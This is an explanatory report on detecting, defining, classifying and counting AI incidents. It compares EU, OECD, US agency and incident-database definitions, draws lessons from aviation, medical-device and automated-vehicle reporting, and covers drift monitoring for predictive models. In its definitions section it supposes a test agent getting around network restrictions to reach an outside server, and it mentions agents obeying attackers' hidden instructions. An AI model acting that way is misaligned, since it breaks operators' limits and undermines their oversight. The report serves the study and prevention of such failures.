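# Incident detection, severity classification and audit logging for AI systems in high-risk sectors

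## What is an AI incident?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. For example, a program that reads medical scans might miss a tumour, or a credit model might reject applicants because of the district they live in. Some definitions also include events that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations that use AI in hospitals, vehicles, power grids, banks and public offices need to notice such events, judge how serious they are, and keep records that let others work out later what happened. Aviation and medicine have done this for decades. The practice is newer in AI, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus, as of July 2025, even on what "incident" means.

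### From the event to the review

The European Commission wrote its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) for companies that will have to report incidents under EU law. In one of its examples, an AI system classifies a patient as low risk, and a doctor therefore misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

The wrong classification is the event, and weeks may pass before anyone knows about it. People detect it when the patient returns in a worse state, a nurse questions the rating, or a routine check shows that the system's accuracy has dropped. Somebody then has to do a first sorting, which engineers call triage, to determine whether anything was actually wrong or the alert is a false positive, whether the AI system played a part, and whether a file on the same fault already exists. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026)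 also places the first severity grade at this stage, because the grade determines which response process follows. Severity means how bad the consequences were or could have been, and a grade given this early is a guess based on little information.

Containment means stopping the harm from continuing. The hospital might switch the system off, return to an earlier version, or have doctors rate every patient themselves. A software update that fixes the fault can also erase the evidence of it. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, a company will have to tell the authorities before it changes a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. It can submit an incomplete report first and a full one later. The last step is the post-incident review, which examines what caused the event and what must change.

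Real cases rarely follow such a neat sequence, and other schemes divide it differently. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), uses the stages prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Preparation covers what an organisation must settle before an incident, such as severity criteria, drills and a fast way to shut a system down. Recovery is a separate stage because someone should check that the containment holds before the system runs again.

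### Providers, deployers and high-risk uses

The hospital in the example probably did not build the system. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the hospital. A bank that builds a credit model and uses it on its own customers is both. The Act uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including importers and distributors, but this report uses it to mean whoever runs and monitors the system in service.

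The Act applies its strictest rules for AI systems in use to those it classes as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two ways a system can fall into this class. The first is that the AI is, or is part of, a product that EU rules require an outside body to assess before sale. Such rules cover medical devices and toys, for example. The second is that the system is intended for one of the particular uses the Act lists in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education and training, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines that putting a person in the loop does not take a system out of the class.

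None of this is binding yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, gives the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Must harm have occurred?

Two of the main definitions require actual harm. One comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Hazards therefore include near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and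 flaws in a system's design or training that have not yet produced any event.

The EU AI Act has a similar list but sets a higher threshold. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, but the European Commission's draft gives examples such as misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. An incident in EU usage can therefore be harmless, whereas the OECD's definition includes harm.

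The AI Incident Database, a public archive that opened in 2020 and draws mostly on press reports, uses a broader definition. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) counts near harm as well as harm, and requires only a credible allegation of either. Near harm means that the system helped set up a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and that something outside the system broke the chain. It is an incident if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and stops, because the safeguard worked. The database classes risks without an event separately, as "issues". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues) described a plan to align that term with the OECD's "hazard", but the October 2026 guide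 still uses "issue".

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA do not require harm in their definition of an incident. Their guidance covers the training and testing of agents, which are AI systems that act on their own towards a goal, and uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where most people would write "AI". It defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. Harm to outsiders affects only the incident's severity. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, whereas the OECD uses the term for an event that nearly caused harm.

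| Definition | Term | Must harm have occurred? | Treatment of a near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, in Perset and Aranda | AI incident | Yes | A hazard |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Yes, and for most kinds it must be serious | Outside the definition |
| AI Incident Database, in Atherton and McGregor | AI incident | No, near harm is enough | An incident, if something outside the system prevented the harm |
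| NIST, NSA and CISA | Control incident | No, a breach of control is enough | A separate category, for near breaches of control |

Suppose an agent under test gets around its network restrictions and reaches an outside company's server, and an engineer cuts the connection before the agent does any damage. The US agencies would call this a control incident, and the OECD would call it a hazard. The database's editors would have to decide whether damage was really close. It would not be a serious incident under the EU Act.

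The definitions differ most on whether harm must have occurred, as Sidhu and colleagues also conclude. They also differ on deliberate misuse. The OECD and the database both count it, but the US agencies do not treat an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as the primary cause of a control incident, since someone did instruct it. The agencies also separate control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, in which an information system is the target, though one event can be both.

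There is a good case for both narrow and broad definitions. A regulator that received every near miss might be overwhelmed, and the European Commission defends the restriction to serious incidents as a filter. An operator who wants to learn before someone gets hurt needs to record near misses too. The sensible course is for organisations to record events widely and use the legal definition to determine which ones they must report externally. Aviation uses the term "incident" more narrowly. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) points out that aviation events with injury, death or enough damage are called "accidents", while "incidents" are less serious.

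Every definition based on harm also needs a link between the AI system and the harm. The Commission and the database's editors use roughly the same test, which is whether the harm would have happened in much the same form without the system. Paeth and colleagues observe that nobody can answer this with certainty, because it concerns events that did not happen. In the low-risk example, a tired doctor might have missed the condition without the system too.

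### One incident or many?

Suppose a faulty update makes a scan-reading model miss fractures in forty patients at five hospitals. This is one incident if counted by cause, five if counted by hospital, and forty if counted by patient. None of the four definitions settles which count is right, and Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem in the field.

Whether related events count as one incident or several affects severity grades as well as statistics. Perset and Aranda allow a series of events to count as a single incident, partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one. For example, forty delayed diagnoses might each be graded as minor even if together they are serious.

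The AI Incident Database had to decide early on what counts as a separate incident. McGregor and colleagues describe at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors held the reports back because none contained a known misidentification. If every misidentification came to light and each counted as a new incident, human editors could not keep up. Their solution was the "variant", an incident that involves the same system, the same causes and similar harms as one already on file. Each variant gets a sub-number under the original record.

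Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide gives working rules for deciding whether a later event needs its own incident record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the investigation is part of the original incident. A separate event with the same system, a similar cause and similar harm is a variant. If the system is unknown or the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link the two records as related. Editors may also open a full new record when merging would hide distinct people, places or consequences.

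The rule works only if the cause is known. Paeth and colleagues found that reports of automated-vehicle crashes often lack the technical detail needed to tell one fault from another. Operators often lack the same detail in the first hours after an event. It seems safer to open a record for each event and link the records once the cause is clear, because merging them early may permanently lose details.

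Some harms also lack a clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process or when the harm ended. Paeth and colleagues see a tension between keeping one record for the whole affair and one for each family. Any published total of AI incidents depends on choices like these. Even with a consistent total, readers can tell little about how safe a system is unless they also know its exposure, meaning how many miles, patients or sessions it handled.

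### Why AI failures are harder to notice

An AI system that goes wrong often keeps producing output, whereas when ordinary software goes down, pages stop loading and users see errors and report them. A mistaken risk rating has the same format as a correct one, arrives just as quickly, and passes any check that looks only at whether the service is running. Conventional programs can also compute wrong values without raising an error, but this is a common way for AI systems to fail, and a plausible answer gives the person reading it no reason to check it.

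Automated monitors miss many incidents. In one analysis of generative-AI cloud services, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure excludes incidents that nobody noticed, and cloud companies have unusually good monitoring, so a hospital or benefits office should probably expect to depend on its staff and the public at least as heavily.

An AI system's behaviour can also vary between runs. A conventional bug usually recurs when an engineer repeats the same steps, and so does a fault in a simple classifier with fixed settings. But a language model or an agent may respond differently to the same request, and NIST, NSA and CISA give this as one reason why established cybersecurity practice is not enough. A complaint may therefore still be valid when an engineer repeats the request and gets a good answer.

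Harm can also occur at a distance from the AI system. In the European Commission's examples of indirect harm, the damage happens through somebody else's decision: a physician relies on a faulty image analysis, a lender refuses a loan, or an employer never sees the applications that a biased filter rejected. The provider may be in another country and see only that its system returned a result, while the applicant sees only the rejection. Some harms are visible only across many cases. Paeth and colleagues cite reports that YouTube disproportionately recommended election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result, a pattern no individual viewer could have detected.

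Several firms may each hold part of the evidence. For the patient-rating tool, the model and its training records might be with one company, the server logs with a cloud host, the settings with a software vendor, and the patient's file with the hospital. Only the patient's file shows the outcome. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. Even pooled evidence may be incomplete, because logs can be too sparse to explain an event, and people can corrupt or destroy them. Who should keep and share which evidence is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, listed the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

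## How do aviation, medicine and road transport report failures?

Aviation, medicine and road transport collected failure reports long before anyone worried about AI incidents, and most proposals for AI reporting borrow from them. The three sectors differ in who has to report, how quickly, and what happens to the person who does. These choices affect what people can learn from the numbers.

### Air accidents and the no-blame rule

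The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the international rules for investigating air accidents in *Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2024). An accident is an event during a flight, from boarding to disembarking, in which someone dies or suffers a serious injury, the aircraft suffers structural damage that would normally need major repair, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event that affected or could have affected safety. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable.

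Many of these criteria are precise enough that investigators in different countries should classify the same event in the same way. For example, an injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, and fatal if the person dies within thirty days. "Highly probable" is harder to judge, because a serious incident differs from an accident only in its outcome. Hong Kong's Air Accident Investigation Authority considers the most credible way the event could have got worse and how effective the remaining defences were. If few or none remained, an accident may have been highly probable. The editors of the AI Incident Database face a similar question when they decide whether an event counts as near harm.

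The country where an accident happens must investigate it. It must also investigate a serious incident, or near miss, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg, and ICAO recommends that it investigate other serious incidents too. ICAO holds few reports on serious incidents compared with accidents, and a working paper for a regional ICAO meeting reports a suspicion, based on this gap, that countries investigate too few serious incidents.

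Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Naming something as a cause does not imply that anyone was at fault, and a safety recommendation must never create a presumption of liability. Courts can still assign blame in separate proceedings. Investigators must also be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may be among the causes.

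The investigating country first notifies the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's home country. It may not wait for missing details before sending the notice. Each of those countries can then send a representative to take part in the investigation. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the airlines' trade association, the investigators should publish a preliminary report within 30 days if the event has drawn heightened public attention. The final report should follow within twelve months if possible, and if it is late, the investigators publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the event. AI has no equivalent of the design country's right to take part, although evidence about an AI failure is often split between the company that built the system and the organisation that used it.

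### NASA's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that this airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

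The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wanted to collect such near misses. The difficulty was that pilots would have had to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA recognised that its enforcement role would put people off and asked NASA to act as a third party. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA providing the money and NASA running it. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

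1. A pilot, air traffic controller, flight attendant, mechanic, dispatcher or anyone else involved files a report online or by post. Filing is voluntary, but people who want legal protection must do it within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they learned or should have learned of it.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. If it describes a hazard that still exists, such as a confusing taxiway marking, NASA can send an alert without names to an organisation with the authority to fix it.
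3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the strip with the reporter's name and the filing date, which serves as proof of filing, and removes all other identifying details.
5. The coded report enters a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

The legal protection falls short of full immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It does not cover accidents, criminal offences or cases that show a lack of competence. It therefore covers honest mistakes that do not lead to an accident, which airlines and regulators would otherwise be least likely to hear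 about.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and roughly 8,800 a month in 2023, when the annual total was 106,087. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA had sent 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, about one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on the alerts, but organisations often do. After one alert, for example, the Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" on a closed piece of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge.

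These yearly totals do not measure how safe flying is, because they also change with the number of flights. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the database.

### Learning or accountability?

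A regulator that takes the no-blame approach and promises not to punish violations loses one way of deterring them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which reviews nine safety-critical industries in the US, finds that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually call for opposite designs. The aviation authorities instead run separate channels, one that requires airlines to report certain accidents and collisions and another that lets individuals report their own errors in confidence.

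Compulsory reporting backed by penalties can also make people safer. A study cited in the same review found that complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. But companies read the wording of such rules closely. In some states that exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key.

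The NASA system is hard to copy. The US railway regulator set up a close imitation, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a neutral operator were evidently not enough to get most companies to take part. The FAA had also involved the aviation industry in designing its system from the beginning, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with labour unions.

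### Medical devices and hospitals

Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting, at least for devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives manufacturers 30 calendar days to report once they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, so the rule covers some near misses. The deadline drops to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals and nursing homes have ten working days to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions.

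The FDA has published reports of medical device failures for decades in a searchable database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Anyone can look up a device and read what went wrong, usually in the manufacturer's words. The agency warns against using the database to calculate failure rates or compare devices, because it omits unreported failures and the number of times each device was used.

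Reporting systems designed for devices that break are a poor fit for AI. Suppose a program that reads scans misses one tumour in twenty, the rate its manufacturer stated when the FDA cleared it. Each miss is serious for the patient, but because the program is performing to specification, a radiologist who notices one may see no reason to report it. If the rate later rises to one in ten, nobody will be able to detect the increase from a single case.

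The existing reports are consistent with this worry. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 events in MAUDE that involved devices with machine learning. In 82% of them, the main problem was the data going into the device. Problems with how people used the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Errors by the algorithms themselves may be underreported, because a misread image is much easier to overlook than one the device cannot process.

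Hospitals also keep internal reporting systems, where staff record falls, wrong doses and other mishaps. The inspector general of the US health department compared these systems with a review of patients' records in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). The systems had captured about 14% of the harm events, partly because staff did not recognise many of them as harm that they ought to report. Aviation can do far better on some kinds of event, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike is easy to recognise, but harm from treatment can look like the illness itself, and most AI errors in a hospital are probably similarly hard to recognise.

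In one hospital study from the same review, 82% of the events staff reported led to no harm and fewer than 1% to major harm. A hospital that recorded only serious injuries from its AI tools would therefore miss most of the events it could learn from. It would also benefit from asking more people about incidents. In a study of an emergency department, staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers found others.

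### Crashes of automated vehicles

Road transport comes closest to having a working national reporting system for AI failures. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times, with the latest amendment taking effect on 16 June 2025. The order applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system is meant to do all the driving under defined conditions, as in a robotaxi. Level 2 driver assistance controls steering and speed, but a human driver must pay attention throughout.

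A crash can be reportable if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline depends on the technology and on what happened:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle hit a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Five days | No report |
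| Only property damage, and it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The time limit for reporting a crash starts when the company receives notice of it, and even an unverified media story or customer complaint counts as notice. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency made its definition of a crash broad and objective so that companies would have to make few judgement calls. Car manufacturers had earlier taken advantage of unclear rules on safety defects, in one case by denying a problem and later recalling vehicles for it.

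The order does not cover near misses, so an operator does not have to report a robotaxi that brakes hard and stops a few centimetres from a cyclist. Some commenters wanted broader reporting, but in May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the requirements unchanged, saying that near-miss reports would add to the companies' workload. It asked for approval to collect crash reports for three more years, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The agency sees the order as a way to get early warning of possible defects, and a list of crashes may be enough for that.

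NHTSA's crash counts are not enough to compare companies. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, and it does not adjust the counts for either. Some companies also learn of a larger share of their crashes than others. A robotaxi usually sends detailed data to its operator, but the manufacturer of a privately owned car with Level 2 assistance may hear of a crash only if the owner reports it. A manufacturer that installs better monitoring will therefore tend to report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

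### Why a count is not a rate

The NASA reports, the device database and the crash data all have the same problem. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

*reports = exposure × harm per use × chance of reporting*

Exposure is how much people use the system. Harm per use is what most readers want to know, but nobody observes it directly.

Reports can double even when harm per use falls. Suppose an operator receives 100 reports about a system in one year and 200 in the next. Over the same period, use triples, and a new complaints form raises the chance that someone reports an incident from 10% to 15%. There were therefore 1,000 incidents in the first year and about 1,333 in the second. Total harm has grown by a third, but because use has tripled, harm per use has fallen by about 56%.

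The answer depends heavily on the chance of reporting, which an operator can usually only guess. The table changes only that guess, with the 200 reports and the tripled use held fixed.

| Chance of reporting in year two | Actual incidents in year two | Change in harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,333 | Down 56% |
| 10% | 2,000 | Down 33% |
| 5% | 4,000 | Up 33% |

If the chance of reporting fell below about 6.7%, the system became more dangerous, and the count alone does not show this. Such a fall is quite possible, because staff get tired of filling in forms or come to accept an error as normal.

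*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six steps that must happen before an incident appears in a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI played a part, make a record, and pass it on. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Because the chances multiply, if each step succeeded 70% of the time, only about 12% of incidents would appear in the database.

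### What the vehicle data can support

Two papers from 2026, which share three authors, try to turn counts of AI incidents into more useful information. Both borrow from public health, where officials have long had to act on incomplete case numbers. They use automated vehicles as a test case because the data are unusually good.

Mengesha and colleagues first have the analyst define exactly who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares them. If reporting biases stay the same, they cancel out, so a trend can be more reliable than either figure it is based on. The result is one of four labels. "Escalating", for instance, means that harm per use is rising while exposure is rising or steady, and "mitigating" means that exposure is growing while harm per use is not. If the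 data are too weak, the analyst declines to choose.

NHTSA's crash counts for automated vehicles were 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The vehicles drove an estimated 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes nearly doubled, but the estimated crash rate fell 42%, from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates gave the label "mitigating" a probability of 91%.

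The mileage is the less reliable part of the calculation. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the 2025 mileage from milestones announced by the robotaxi company Waymo, scaled up by Waymo's market share. One source implied a share of 49% and another 68%, so they took the average. Using 68% gives a rate of about 7.5 crashes per million miles, a fall of about 21%, while using 49% gives a fall of about 54%. The crash rate falls either way, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

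The chance that a crash was reported also changed halfway through 2025. The June amendment dropped some minor crashes and most duplicate reports, so the later count covers less than the earlier one. Mengesha and colleagues do not adjust for this. The amendment seems unlikely to explain the whole fall, because it would have had to remove around 740 reports in about half a year. Even a smaller effect would mean that the real fall was less than 42%.

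*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether press reports could replace compulsory ones. California requires companies that test automated vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, so it collects the exposure data that NHTSA does not. The paper compares the state's collision records from 2019 to early 2025 with the AI Incident Database, which relies mostly on news reports. The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not raise it much.

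They then used each series to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", as health agencies do for an epidemic. The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Several turning points in the collision data also did not appear in the news-based record, including one in 2020 that probably reflects changes in testing during the pandemic. This is strong evidence against using press coverage to track the safety of a technology, even one that journalists follow as closely as self-driving cars.

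Abraham and colleagues' results on the trend are weaker. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat between late 2020 and late 2024 while the rate per mile declined, which they take as a sign that the incidents are explained by growth in driving rather than increasing danger. But the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data are compatible with either a falling rate or no change. With at most four incidents a month, a significant result would have been surprising.

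Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should use its knowledge of the industry to interpret the incident counts. They illustrate this by reading the incident reports themselves and identifying three changes in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its competitor Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a weak test, since they already knew the history. They also assume that companies seldom make their cars less safe, which leaves mileage as the only thing that can affect the number of incidents. An expert who makes that assumption could not discover that a software update had made the cars more dangerous.

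Chatbots show how large the gap between recorded and actual incidents can be when nobody has to report them. In a second case study, Mengesha and colleagues looked for US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They estimated that there were about 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, by extending OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. These estimates are rough, and the simulation gave only a 59% probability to "mitigating". Still, a sixfold rise in entries based on news reports is of very little use for measuring a problem on that scale.

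### Does the comparison with aviation hold?

Aviation's reporting systems depend on the industry having a small number of airlines, licensed staff and standard equipment. The FAA knows which companies to ask, and it can persuade pilots to report by offering to waive a penalty. An office worker who relies on a chatbot's false answer has no licence at risk and so has no such incentive to report. A fault in one aircraft is relevant to every other aircraft of the same type, but two companies may use the same language model with different instructions, documents and tools, so a failure at one may never occur at the other.

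*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* also describes political obstacles. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Most of their staff have no union to help run a reporting programme. Working closely with airlines has helped the FAA get reports, but a regulator that worked as closely with the leading AI companies might end up serving them instead of supervising them. The review leaves open whether AI should follow the FAA's model.

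Supporters of reporting can also point to examples outside aviation. Pesticides cause harm in scattered places, often to people who never bought them, and the US learns about it from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments. The US Coast Guard runs a single contact point for oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies, and forwards each report to the right agency. NASA lists healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity among the American professions that have built reporting systems modelled on its own. This shows that people outside aviation consider the idea worth trying, though the railways found that a copied system does not necessarily work.

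I think their best reply would be to separate collecting reports from interpreting them. Confidential reporting in NASA's style may well depend on licences, unions and trust, but adjusting report counts for exposure and under-reporting does not. Epidemiologists make these adjustments for diseases that spread through millions of people who never report their illness, and Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI systems pose a similar problem. Adjusting for exposure requires a figure for how much a system is used, which for most AI systems only the provider or the deployer has.

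It also works badly for deliberate harm. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and failed attempts seldom become known, so Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Even a correct diagnosis may be of little use if nobody can act on it. After an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company suspended its automated driving and regulators investigated. Abraham and colleagues contrast this with deepfake software, which anonymous users have copied thousands of times and no authority can recall.

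How well the comparison holds therefore depends on how the AI system is used. A hospital triage tool has a known provider, a known deployer and licensed doctors who already work under reporting rules, and the hospital can count how many patients the tool has rated. These conditions are much closer to an airline's than to those of a chatbot on a private phone, even if the tool and the chatbot use the same language model.

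## How do operators notice that a predictive model is failing?

A predictive model takes the facts of a case and returns a score or a class. A hospital's model might estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a bank's might estimate the chance that an applicant will default on a loan. These models go on producing scores when they are wrong, so the operator has to look for trouble deliberately. There are four things to watch:

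| What to watch | Question for a sepsis alert | When an answer is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Do patients and their test results resemble those the developers used? | At once |
| Outputs | Does the model flag the usual share of patients? | At once |
| Calibration | Of the patients rated at 20% risk, do about 20 in 100 develop sepsis? | After the outcome |
| Outcomes | How often was the model wrong? | After the outcome |

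Engineers call the true answer for a case its label. Checks on a model's inputs and outputs do not need labels, so they can raise an alarm within hours, but they cannot show that the predictions are wrong.

Operators need to check calibration separately because a model can rank patients well and still give the wrong risk for each one. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If a faulty update halved every score, the AUROC would not change, but doctors would see a patient with a 40% risk rated at 20%.

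Calibration is hard to judge from a small number of cases. If a bank accepts 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%, it expects five defaults. Eight defaults would be weak evidence that the model is wrong, because eight or more would occur about 13% of the time even if the model were correct. Eighty defaults among 1,000 such customers, the same 8% rate, would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

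### Testing the inputs for drift

A bank may wait twelve months to learn who has defaulted. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, it checks whether today's customers resemble the ones in the data behind the model. The standard tool is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst divides an attribute such as income into bands and compares each band's share of customers now (*p*) with its share when the bank built the model (*q*):

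*PSI = sum over all bands of (p − q) × ln(p / q)*

Suppose the low, middle and high income bands held 30%, 50% and 20% of customers, and now hold 20%, 50% and 30%. The population stability index (PSI) is about 0.08, because the low and high bands contribute about 0.04 each and the middle band contributes nothing. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates a stable distribution and one above 0.25 indicates a large shift.

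The index misses movement within a band. It also misses a change in the relationship between two attributes if the analyst tests them one at a time. It can also overstate a shift. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small band can dominate the total. A band that shrinks from 5% of customers to 0.1% adds 0.19 by itself. The paper proposes replacing the fixed thresholds with a statistical test.

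The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares old and new data without grouping values into bands. For every income level, the analyst computes the share of customers at or below it in each dataset, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With 100 customers in each sample, the gap must exceed about 19 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 in each, 0.6 points is enough. A small clinic can therefore overlook a large shift, while a big bank gets alarms about shifts too small to matter. The test is also less sensitive to changes at the extremes, where the riskiest cases often are. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the shift instead of its significance, for instance by how much the two distributions overlap, which is 90% in the income example.

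Neither method shows what caused a shift. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's credit for its advertising, all customers look riskier although nothing about them has changed. The opposite failure is worse, because the inputs may not change at all when something like inflation makes customers with the same income and history more likely to default.

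### Does drift mean that the model is wrong?

Operators who track only a model's performance scores can miss a change in its input data. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Their model's average AUROC across 14 conditions barely changed. A detector that compared new images and model outputs with older ones did pick up the pandemic's arrival, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues treat such an alarm as a reason to re-test the model. That seems right, since none of the 14 conditions was COVID-19.

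When the researchers artificially raised the share of male patients, their detector gave a significant result only with samples of 4,000 images and a 40% increase. It never did with 500 images. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one would need months.

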